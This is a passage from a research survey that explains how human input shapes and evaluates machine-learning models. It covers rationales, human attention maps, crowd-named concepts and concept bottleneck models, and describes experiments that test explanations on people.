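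*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It guided the top-layer attention of four small language models on 14 versions of six tasks, including detecting hate speech and recognising arguments. Average performance improved in about half of the 56 combinations of model and task version, but consistently across runs in only ten. Five of those ten involved BERT, the oldest of the four models, and none involved GPT-Neo. These counts are uncertain because each combination had only three runs.

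The largest benefit came when BERT recognised arguments on topics missing from its training data. Its score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. This gain in robustness matters most to developers who expect new subject matter, but none of the other three models improved on the new topics. The experiment also measured performance without checking other attribution methods, so it does not show that BERT relied more on the marked words.

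To judge whether a set of rationales is worth buying, a developer can run a pilot that trains the intended model with and without rationales. This is a safer guide than "sufficiency", the model's confidence in the right answer given the full text minus its confidence given only the marked words. If the model is 90% confident with the full text and 88% confident with the marked words, the difference is 0.02, so the marked words are nearly enough on their own. Kamp and colleagues expected rationales with a small difference to help most, but sufficiency did not reliably predict the benefit.

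They also compared two ways of combining rationales from several people, keeping every word that anyone had marked or only the words that everyone had marked. The first mostly worked better for hate speech. As with soft labels, discarding disputed judgements seems to remove useful information. However, the first method also kept more words, which could explain part of the difference.

### Separating the two losses

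Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that the combined loss is part of the problem because its two losses can pull the model's parameters in opposite directions, so training makes little progress on either. In their experiments on images, an existing method that used a combined loss rarely did better than training on labels alone.

Their alternative alternates between two steps:

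1. Update the whole network to reduce the classification loss.
2. Hide everything in the image except the marked region, and record the features that the network extracts from what remains. Then adjust a single added layer so that the features of the full image become more like them.

The second step changes only the added layer, so it cannot undo what the rest of the network has just learned. It also compares features directly and needs no attribution method.

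Tao and Shokri checked the result with new test images instead of attribution maps. They trained networks to distinguish simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads. The marks covered the tip of the triangle or the curve of the circle. They then removed the bodies and tested the networks on the triangles and circles alone. A network that had learned the intended rule should still classify these correctly.

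| Training images | Labels only | Combined loss | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

The advantage was largest with few images. It disappeared in the set of 1,000 images in which one class made up only 10% (83.4% with labels only, 82.5% with two steps). In another test, the researchers added small squares to the training images, with the position or colour of each square indicating the label, then tested the networks on images without squares. The two-step networks again did best, which suggests that the marks made them less dependent on the squares.

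This is better evidence of real reliance than an improved attention map, but the conditions were favourable. The networks had at most three convolutional layers, and two of the three datasets consisted of simple shapes with an exact rule. The third contained photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size, and the marks there also covered a feature known to separate the classes. Crowd workers marking ordinary photographs would often be less precise.

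Marking the evidence also has to be worth the money. Tao and Shokri estimate that a label costs 1.2 cents and drawing a box costs 3.6 cents. If each marked image needs both, it costs as much as four images with labels alone. Their method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of at least three and sometimes ten, so it would save money in some cases but not others. The case for it is stronger when new images are scarce, as with rare diseases.

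### Mismatched rationales as a control

Adding rationales to training might make a model more robust even if their content is irrelevant, because the extra task might discourage the model from memorising its examples. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested this by training a language model to write a rationale along with each answer, using rationales that had been shuffled so that they no longer matched their examples. On natural language inference, this model was less robust than one trained on the correct rationales, so the content mattered.

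The type of reason also mattered. On commonsense questions, 1,000 reasons why the other answers were wrong made the model worse, as did 1,000 explanations in continuous prose. Reasons that supported the right answer worked better than either. The researchers suggest that the other types may have been too long or less relevant to the label.

Developers can also put rationales into a prompt without training the model on them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four language models from 2024. Each prompt contained six worked examples, with either no rationales or rationales written by people, the model itself or another model. Two of the six datasets had human rationales.

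| Rationales in the prompt | Commonsense questions | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| Written by people | 77.3% | 72.6% |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Written by the model itself | 75.3% | 71.1% |

Human rationales made no clear difference on either task. Model-written rationales helped much more on some other tasks. Rationales from GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy at spotting sarcasm from 58.7% to 80.1%. That task had no human rationales, so the result does not show whether people would have written better ones. Asking the models to reason step by step, without any examples, already gave 75.2%.

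Dhaini and colleagues then swapped rationales between examples. In prompts whose examples they had selected with a measure of faithfulness, swapping the human rationales lowered accuracy on natural language inference by 10.6 points and had almost no effect on commonsense questions. Adding human rationales to randomly selected examples had raised inference accuracy by just 0.2 points, so comparing only matched and mismatched rationales could overstate their benefit. Wrong rationales can lower accuracy even when right ones barely raise it, so an experiment needs a version with no rationales as well as a mismatched one.

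### Training on maps of where people look

People can mark the regions of a photograph that make an object recognisable. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from an online game called ClickMe. A player selected parts of a photograph, which appeared on a blank canvas, while a partner tried to recognise the object as quickly as possible. The maps cover 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and record how likely players were to select each pixel. The partner was a neural network, so the human players may have learned to choose regions that helped the network.

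The researchers first compared these maps with the attributions of 84 existing networks. They scaled the scores so that 100% meant a network agreed with people as closely as two groups of people agreed with each other. The highest score was 38%. Among the more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate one scored 22%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates this trade-off, which also appeared in two other sets of human data. Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks may partly be exploiting accidental patterns in ImageNet, so the trade-off need not mean that relying on different regions from people makes a network better.

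They then trained four networks with a combined loss that compared each network's attributions with the human map at several levels of detail, ignoring regions of below-average importance. For one network, a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Two others improved similarly. The fourth network's agreement also rose substantially, but its accuracy improved little.

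The researchers measured the higher agreement with the attribution method they had trained on, so it could have the same weakness as in the text experiments. A separate experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible, gave them about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal, and tested the networks on the same photographs. The guided vision transformer needed less of the image than the unguided one to decide accurately, and its results were closer to people's, although training had not targeted these decisions. It therefore seems to have made better use of the regions people consider important.

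The evidence on robustness is weaker. The networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the collection they had trained on, but this does not show that they would do better on photographs from a new source.

### Training on judgements of similarity

People can also guide a model by choosing the odd one out among three images, without pointing to any evidence. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used such choices to fit a simple transformation of the features inside existing image models. The adjusted models agreed with people more often on new images and on two other sets of similarity judgements.

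Muttenthaler and colleagues built on this approach when they used a teacher model to improve accuracy on difficult natural photographs. Only part of their training signal came directly from people.

| Part of the signal | Source |
|---|---|
| 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 images | 12,340 people |
| How uncertain people were about each choice | A statistical model fitted to those choices |
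| Which new images to compare | Groups formed from the teacher model's features |
| Answers for 10 million new sets of three images | The teacher model, adjusted to imitate people |

The teacher's answers contained its own knowledge as well as what it had learned from people. To separate the two, the researchers trained other models on answers from the same teacher without the human adjustment. These models also became much better at learning new categories from a single example, so most of that gain came from the teacher and the training method. The human adjustment added a small benefit, improving results in 80 of 110 comparisons.

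The researchers report this control for learning from one example, but not for their robustness tests, where their evidence is indirect. The teacher itself improved on new subpopulations, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog, when they trained it on the human-adjusted answers. It could not have gained this from its own knowledge, so they suggest that the human part of the signal mattered more there. But the selection of images could also have helped, since training on randomly chosen sets worked much less well in another comparison. The share of the robustness gain that came from people is therefore unknown.

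The gains also depended on the type of change. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points on the difficult natural photographs, but by only 1.8 points on images with noise, blur and similar damage, and by 1.4 points on sketches, sculptures and other renditions. SigLIP, one of the strongest models, became slightly worse on both the damaged images and the renditions. For its successor, SigLIP 2, the effect across the out-of-distribution tests was negligible or negative. Human similarity judgements may add less as the original models improve.

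This method seems less open to the kind of gaming that Ferreira and colleagues found. When Muttenthaler and colleagues examined one model layer by layer, its features had moved in the same general direction in every layer, and moved further in those near the top. The models also improved on tasks that training had not targeted. Without the human adjustment, images from the same narrow category moved further apart, apparently because they differed in superficial ways such as colour and style.

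When the researchers trained models directly on the human choices, the models overfitted to the small set of images, and their accuracy at learning ImageNet categories from one example almost always fell below that of the original model. This helps explain why the researchers needed a teacher. A developer who can collect more human choices for this kind of training should probably spread them over more images instead of asking again about the same ones.

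## Naming and correcting the concepts a model uses

An attribution map shades the parts of a photograph that influenced an output, but it does not show which property of those parts mattered. *CRAFT* describes such maps as showing "where" a model looks but not "what" it sees there. Suppose a model labels a photograph "ambulance" and the map shades an orange stripe on the vehicle's side. The model may rely on the stripe, on the colour orange, or on the side view of a pale vehicle. Each would lead to different mistakes; a model that relies on orange, for example, may label an orange delivery van an ambulance.

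Looking at more maps does not always show which concept a model uses. Some software collects similar image patches from many photographs and presents them as one concept. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a set that contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark stomach, where the shared concept could be the colour grey or parts of a shark. Another approach tests a concept the developer already has in mind, but needs 50 to 150 example images of it. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues) describes the same choice between manual work that requires knowledge of the subject and automatic methods that are often noisy.

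### From shaded areas to named concepts

Balayn and colleagues asked people to name what the shaded areas show, and used statistics to connect the names to the model's outputs:

1. Run the model on a random sample of images and compute an attribution map for each.
2. Show each image and its map to three crowd workers. They draw boxes around the things they recognise in the shaded areas, name each one, and add attributes such as colour or texture.
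3. Clean the descriptions. Software corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings, such as "belly" and "stomach".
4. Make a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. Enter 1 if workers named the concept in that image and 0 if they did not.
5. Test whether each concept occurs with a particular output more often than chance would predict, and measure the strength of the association.

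The measure of strength is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With two possible outputs, it is:

V = √(χ² / N)

N is the number of images, and χ² grows with the gap between the observed counts and those expected if the concept and the output were unrelated. Suppose a model labels 100 images "ambulance" and 100 "van", and workers name a stripe in 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. If the stripe and the label were unrelated, the expected count would be 35 in each group. The observed counts give a χ² of 54.9 and a V of 0.52.

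Developers can also combine columns to ask about several concepts at once, or about a concept's absence, which a map can't highlight. In one experiment, the absence of both stripes and a flashing light was associated with the output "van" (V = 0.47).

### How well the names work

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary image model has learned, so Balayn and colleagues planted patterns for their method to find. They added dates to photographs of pedestrians and trained models to classify the people as male or female. In one version, photographs of women had either a white date or a yellow date with a time, and photographs of men had either a yellow date or a white date with a time, so neither the colour nor the presence of a time indicated the label alone. The method correctly ranked combinations such as "yellow hour" highest (V = 0.60). It also found accidental patterns in ordinary photographs.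 A model that recognised tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, relied partly on human faces.

In these tests, the researchers themselves described the maps so that differences between crowd workers wouldn't affect the results. They then compared a crowd's results with their own on photographs of lobsters, sharks and tench. Precision is the share of the crowd's concepts that matched the researchers' concepts, and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd also found.

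| Detail of the researchers' concepts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to vocabulary. The crowd wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish", and distinguished several kinds of fin where the researchers had written only "fin". This makes the crowd look worse than it was, but differences in wording also cause problems for the method. If the software fails to group synonyms, it splits one concept across several columns and weakens each association. It can also group unrelated words, as when it put a lobster's antenna with terms for network equipment.

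About 300 images were enough to find nearly all the concepts with a V above 0.2, and 100 were enough for those above 0.4. These figures come from tasks with two or three classes. Tasks with many more classes would probably need more images.

A strong association does not prove that the model uses a concept. In another test with added text, "coat" was statistically significant because coats appeared next to the text, and in more photographs of women than of men. Its V was only 0.19, and the researchers treat values below 0.2 as unreliable. Errors in the attribution maps can also make the names wrong. A suspected concept therefore needs the same check as a written failure report, editing some photographs to see whether the outputs change.

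### Comparing expected and learned concepts

A list of the concepts a model uses is more informative alongside a list of those it should use. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu, Gadiraju, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected both lists for models that recognise rooms. In their example, a model confidently labels a kitchen "conference room". The saliency map highlights a chair and the ceiling, while people identify the kitchen by its microwave, oven, counter and sink. The model's list is therefore missing the oven and should not include the chair.

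To collect the expected concepts, the researchers used software to list the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. Workers removed the software's mistakes, rated the relevance of each remaining item from 1 to 20, and added anything missing. They then ticked the smallest set of items that would identify the room. Working from a list is easier than inventing concepts from nothing, which the 2020 proposal had expected crowds to do. Other workers named the things shaded in the attribution maps.

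Each comparison can predict errors on photographs that nobody has examined. The researchers grouped photographs with similar contents and appearance, and had people examine one from each group. If the model had made a confident error on that photograph, the method flagged as likely errors the others in the group on which the model was also confident. Knowing which concepts a model uses can therefore help people predict where it will fail. For example, a model that treats a sofa as proof of a living room will probably mislabel conference rooms that contain sofas.

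The researchers tested this with 300 examined photographs from each of two collections. They had induced errors by removing concepts from some training images, such as ovens from kitchens. For the larger collection, one model was confidently wrong on 86% of the photographs flagged for a surplus concept, and the method found 52% of all such errors. For missing concepts, the figures were 71% and 53%.

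Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report an average improvement of 31% over the guided search by Lakkaraju and colleagues on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The improvement differed by type of error, at about 44% for surplus concepts and 18% for missing ones. For missing concepts on the larger collection, it was at most 5%. Some planted patterns were also hard to find. When the missing concept was a woman at a table in a conference room, only 9% of the flagged photographs in the larger collection were real errors.

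Together, the two human tasks raised precision by 26% and recall by 10% compared with a version without people. Most of this benefit came from describing the concepts the model used. Adding the expected concepts to the descriptions accounted for about 5% on each measure, and helped precision most when people had examined few photographs. The researchers used the concepts to find errors but not to repair a model, so they did not test whether this knowledge makes a model more robust.

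### Practitioners looking for faults

Developers still have to notice a suspicious concept and understand what it implies. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty model that classified ten kinds of bird. The practitioners' tool included attribution maps, lists of crowd-named concepts and a search function. One planted fault made the model rely on cacti to recognise gila woodpeckers. Another made it rely on the colour red to recognise pine grosbeaks, because the training photographs left out the yellow females.

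Two-thirds of the practitioners found faults. The average was 3.5 faults with a suitable remedy, and the most successful practitioner found seven. Five suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female grosbeaks. These figures may overstate the tool's usefulness. The researchers discussed four specific failures with each participant after letting them explore, and the plotted results leave out three experienced practitioners who had found fewer than two faults. There was also no comparison group using attribution maps alone, so it is unclear from the study how much the named concepts added.

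The practitioners often missed cases where the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason. They usually started from a table of the model's mistakes, so they didn't suspect problems in classes it predicted accurately. But a model that recognises woodpeckers by the cacti in the photos may be accurate until it is given a photo of a woodpecker without cacti. A review published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, describes a similar result in an experiment on attribution methods, where people judged models mainly by their wrong predictions and paid less attention to odd explanations.

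Participants also misread explanations. Some assumed that whatever the model used in a correct prediction must be relevant. One decided from a few photographs that the model relied too much on colour in general, found other photographs that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for more specific faults. All but one participant preferred pictures to text, but the text lists helped some quickly spot suspicious concepts such as "cactus" and "water". It would therefore make sense for a tool to show the main concepts for every class, including the accurate ones, and prompt users to check them.

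### Models that predict concepts first

Developers can also choose the concepts before training and build a model around them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two parts:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, predicts a set of concepts ĉ from the input x. The second part, f, predicts the answer ŷ from those concepts alone. The training data therefore needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers. Once the model is in use, a person who sees that a concept's predicted value is wrong can replace it, and f recalculates the answer.

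Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3, using two concepts scored from 0 to 1:

severity = 0.3 + 1.2 × narrowed joint + 1.0 × bone spur

The model gives 0.9 for a narrowed joint and 0.8 for a bone spur, so the severity is 0.3 + 1.08 + 0.80 = 2.18, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the bone spur score to 0. The severity falls to 1.38, which rounds to grade 1. The radiologist can see how the correction changed the grade.

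Koh and colleagues tested such models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The table shows results without any corrections.

| Test | Ordinary model | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: typical error in grade | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Birds: wrong species | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Birds on changed backgrounds: wrong species | 62.7% | 48.2% |

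Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers made these corrections by replacing the model's concept predictions with values that radiologists had already recorded, and treated those values as correct. No radiologist worked with the model in this experiment.

The last row of the table is direct evidence of greater robustness. The researchers trained the models on images that showed each species against one kind of background, such as a forest path, then changed the pairings for the test. An ordinary model could learn to identify a species by its background. A concept such as "black wings" belongs to many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds and was less tied to any one of them. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to have the same effect.

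### Information hidden in the scores

A concept score can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. For example, a model might give "black wings" a score of 0.83 when there is forest behind the bird and 0.87 when there is sea. A reader would take both scores to mean that the wings are probably black, but f can use the difference to identify the background. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage makes the list of concepts an unfaithful explanation, and it can make corrections harmful, because changing the score to 1 removes information f had learned to use.

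Koh and colleagues saw corrections fail in this way. When they trained both parts of the X-ray model together and gave little weight to getting the concepts right, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. They explain that the model's scores no longer matched the concepts well. A developer can avoid part of this problem by training f on the true concept labels. In Koh and colleagues' tests, that version benefited most from corrections but did slightly worse without them.

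Researchers are still studying leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared several designs and found that corrections worked almost equally well in all of them on a set of animal photographs where every model retained little irrelevant information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes training with a penalty on the extra information. The resulting models became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

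If two species differ only in leg length and the model's list of concepts doesn't include leg length, no correction to the listed concepts can separate them. Developers can let some information from the input bypass the concepts, but this may include information about a concept that a person has corrected, which would weaken the correction. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models with such a bypass become much worse when inputs are noisy.

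Adding the missing concept to the list avoids the bypass but raises the cost of annotation. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring What Matters* that labelling every example for m concepts multiplies this cost by m. Of the 123 papers they reviewed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, which has noisy, missing and subjective concept labels. They also see no clear practical purpose in correcting its concepts, which means that much of the evidence on corrections comes from a task that few people need a model to do.

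*Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) cites a study in which mistakes in concept labels reduced both accuracy and the benefit of corrections, mostly through a small set of vulnerable concepts. Developers could therefore pay for extra judgements on those concepts instead of relabelling everything.

### When the person is wrong or unsure

Most experiments simulate corrections with recorded labels, but a real person may make mistakes or be unable to tell. Suppose the radiologist in the example is only 70% sure that the spur is a flaw in the image. Entering a 0.3 probability that the spur is real gives a severity of 1.68, which rounds to grade 2. The grade therefore depends on whether the model accepts a probability as a correction, or only a yes or no.

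In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people on Prolific to each describe 28 properties of two bird photographs. For every property, such as wing colour, people could choose several plausible values and give each a probability. They tended to set probabilities too high for likely values and too low for unlikely ones, and most often entered 0 or 100. Some photographs hid the relevant part of the bird, so even an expert could not have been certain.

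When the researchers used these answers as corrections, some changed a wrong prediction to a right one and others did the opposite. About half of the photographs were ones the models had got wrong, so the test was harder than ordinary use. Training on soft concept labels made models better at handling uncertain corrections, but labels that were too uncertain made them worse.

An older set of labels for the same birds recorded uncertainty more simply, noting only whether people were guessing, probably right or definitely right. Collins and colleagues had to decide what probability "probably" stood for, and their choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. A developer who offers "probably" as an answer should ask a few intended users what they mean by it, or check how often they are right when they choose it.

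Newer models can partly allow for mistakes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections in which each simulated answer had a 10% or 20% chance of being wrong. When the chance was 20%, a model designed to allow for errors scored 93.7% on the bird photographs, on a measure that summarises performance as corrections are made. The other models scored at most 84.0%. However, the simulated mistakes were random, and people's mistakes are more likely to concentrate on concepts that are hard to see.

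Even corrections based on recorded labels can introduce new errors. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), editing the concepts present in each bird photograph raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 61% of the wrong predictions but made 10% of the right ones wrong, which is about 14 new right answers and 8 new wrong ones per 100 photographs. A single edit can be easier to justify. In the same paper, a false "barbershop" prediction was corrected by setting the concept "a sign that says barbershop" to zero, because the photograph contained no such sign.

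The order of corrections matters because people rarely have time to check every concept. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes the lack of a principled way to choose which concepts to correct. Koh and colleagues asked about groups of bird concepts in random order, so many of their corrections probably made no difference. Skirzyński and colleagues start with the concepts most likely to change the prediction. The results of Collins and colleagues suggest that the chosen concepts should also be ones the person can judge from the input.

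### Concepts in systems built on language models

Typed decision models, as Skirzyński and colleagues call them, now apply the same design to language models. A developer writes a fixed set of questions. For each question, a language model chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives each answer a probability. A rule then turns the answers into a decision, which might be whether an AI agent may take its next action. The questions are the concepts, so a person can inspect an answer, correct it and apply the rule again.

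A strict rule makes small errors add up. If an action is allowed only when all m answers are favourable, and each answer has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the chance of wrongly blocking a safe action is:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

With 27 questions and a 1% error rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 24%. Skirzyński and colleagues derive the formula for a model that checks the 27 rules of a Sudoku board, but it applies to any checklist of this kind. Adding questions can fill gaps in the concepts, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

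Concepts can also be ordinary text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a system describes an image in words, and a text classifier predicts the answer from the description. The researchers took the 20 classes with the most errors in each data set and added one concept from the correct class to each description. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on photographs of flowers. The researchers used the correct answer to choose each concept, so the gain shows that the text influences the prediction, but it does not show how much a person who did not know the answer could improve accuracy.

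## Testing explanations on people

Developers use shaded maps, named concepts and written reasons to help people understand a model. Tests on the model can check whether an explanation is faithful, but only an experiment with people can show whether they understand the explanation and make better decisions with it. In many such experiments, explanations have helped less than their designers expected.

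### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person in understandable terms. They argue that researchers had mostly judged interpretability by intuition, and they divide evaluation into three levels.

| Level | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on a real task | Doctors diagnose patients with a model's help |
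| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task | People predict a model's output from an explanation |
| Functionally grounded | None | A program counts the features a model uses |

Tests on real tasks give the strongest evidence because they measure the result the developer wants, but they take specialists' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using human-written explanations as a baseline. Simplified tasks are cheaper and allow larger samples, but they have to keep whatever makes the real task difficult, such as time pressure at a hospital bedside. Measures that don't involve people are proxies, and they are most appropriate after human experiments have validated them.

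Ratings by language models are a newer proxy, and they can be wrong about what helps people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write explanations of how to find a fault in a circuit with few tests. Other language models rated these explanations highly. On two other tasks, the raters preferred the machine-written explanations to expert-written templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. The researchers then taught 144 people with examples alone, with the machine-written explanations, or with short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks. The expert explanations did help with circuits among the 56 people who had started well, but this was an exploratory analysis that needs repeating.

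### Preferences

In the simplest human test, people choose which of two explanations they prefer. Their choices measure how plausible or appealing an explanation is, but people may prefer one that does not help them.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to assess six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the solutions. People preferred formats with an explicit plan or a list of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, they also wrongly flagged more correct solutions, and they often reported high trust but little willingness to check.

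### Predicting the model's output

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. A forward-prediction test has three steps:

1. Show people practice inputs with the model's outputs, and give one group explanations as well.
2. Show both groups new inputs and ask what the model will output.
3. Compare their predictions with the real outputs.

The group without explanations is the control, because people can often predict an output from practice or general knowledge. The test also needs inputs that the model gets wrong, because otherwise someone who knows the right answers can predict every output without understanding the model. If people see explanations in step 2, the wording must not reveal the output. In a harder version, people say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output.

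*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its formula or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. People who saw the two-feature formula could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

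These people predicted the model's outputs best. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting outputs, so showing a complex model in full may make it harder to understand.

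### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

An error-detection test measures whether explanations help people judge outputs:

1. Choose some outputs that are right and some that are wrong.
2. Show people each output with its explanation and ask whether it is right. Alternatively, show several possible answers, each with an explanation, and ask which is right.
3. Report the results for right and wrong outputs separately.

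People should not be able to solve the task from their own knowledge. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used bird photographs and hid the species names. It tested four kinds of explanation in 19 studies of 50 people each. Grad-CAM and BagNet shade parts of the photograph, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of it to patches from training photographs. The table shows how often people believed a prediction when they were shown one prediction at a time.

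| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute people's frequent belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. However, no group saw the predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge by. The results therefore do not show that the explanations caused people to believe wrong predictions.

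In another task, people tried to pick the right answer from four candidates, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. When Kim and colleagues instead asked which answer the model had given, people identified it 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The shading was more useful for working out what the model had chosen than for noticing that it was mistaken. Automatic scores for how well the shading covered the object were not meaningfully related to people's choices, which is another reason to validate proxies.

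After the task, people rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and this average fell to 3.5 once they learned their scores.

*HIVE* may underrate the two methods that use patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid the activation values and grouped the patches by class, which does not match the way many such models work. Kim and colleagues simplified these explanations because the full versions proved too complex in pilot studies.

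### Recognising what activates part of a model

Some researchers explain the parts of a network instead of its outputs. A unit is a small component whose activation, a number, rises for certain inputs. To test whether people can tell what a unit responds to, researchers:

1. find the images that activate it most and least strongly;
2. show people nine of each as references;
3. show two new images, one from each extreme, and ask which belongs with the strongly activating set;
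4. compare the share of correct choices with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave this test to more than 1,900 people. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (2014, 6.8 million parameters) to one with 89 million parameters. When the references were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither more parameters nor training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made the units easier to interpret.

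The 80% accuracy also came from the easiest version of the test. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the most extreme new images with slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation. People had recognised what the unit responded to most strongly, but understood much less of its ordinary behaviour.

One comparison in this study links interpretability to adversarial robustness. When the references were synthetic images made to activate a unit strongly, people did significantly better with a network trained to resist deliberate attacks than with the ordinary version. But photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for both networks.

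Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a control to expose a flaw in the test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, because people could still eliminate the option that resembled the weakly activating references. Zimmermann and colleagues had scored these models at 83% and 80%. The first model's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the second's is about 27 points above, so the second model now ranks higher.

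Colin and colleagues designed tests without multiple-choice answers, so people could not succeed by eliminating options. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, whereas a single unit in the model often responds to several. People saw examples of a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph or described it in words.

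The researchers analysed answers from 377 people on six models. On the clicking test, where guessing would score 50, a model trained on labelled images scored 86. Four "foundation models" of about the same size, trained on broad image collections without such labels, scored between 71 and 80. The test used photographs and categories from ImageNet, which may favour models trained to predict such categories. People were most confident when they described features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking test.

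People could locate features more easily in models that grouped broad categories, such as animals and plants, more as people do (a rank correlation of 0.84). How closely a model agreed with people about which parts of an image matter had almost no correlation with how easily they could locate its features (0.14). Colin and colleagues therefore suggest training models on odd-one-out judgements, the method that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to improve robustness. The 0.84 correlation is a reason to try this, but it comes from only six models and doesn't show that the training would work.

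Tests of individual features are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people took an average of 25 minutes to name two image features and predict their activation on new examples. Asking people for their opinions is quicker. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five PhD students used a tool to explore the features of a news classifier for half an hour. The students liked the tool, but some found the features hard to interpret or could not reproduce their behaviour with new text. The researchers did not test whether the students had understood the features correctly. Such interviews can help improve a tool, but showing that it makes a model interpretable requires a test with right and wrong answers.

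### Deciding with and without an explanation

The most practical test measures what people do with a model's advice:

1. Randomly assign people to see the model's answers alone or with an explanation.
2. Give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers.
3. Ask them to accept or reject each answer, or to make their own decision.
4. Calculate how often each group accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones.

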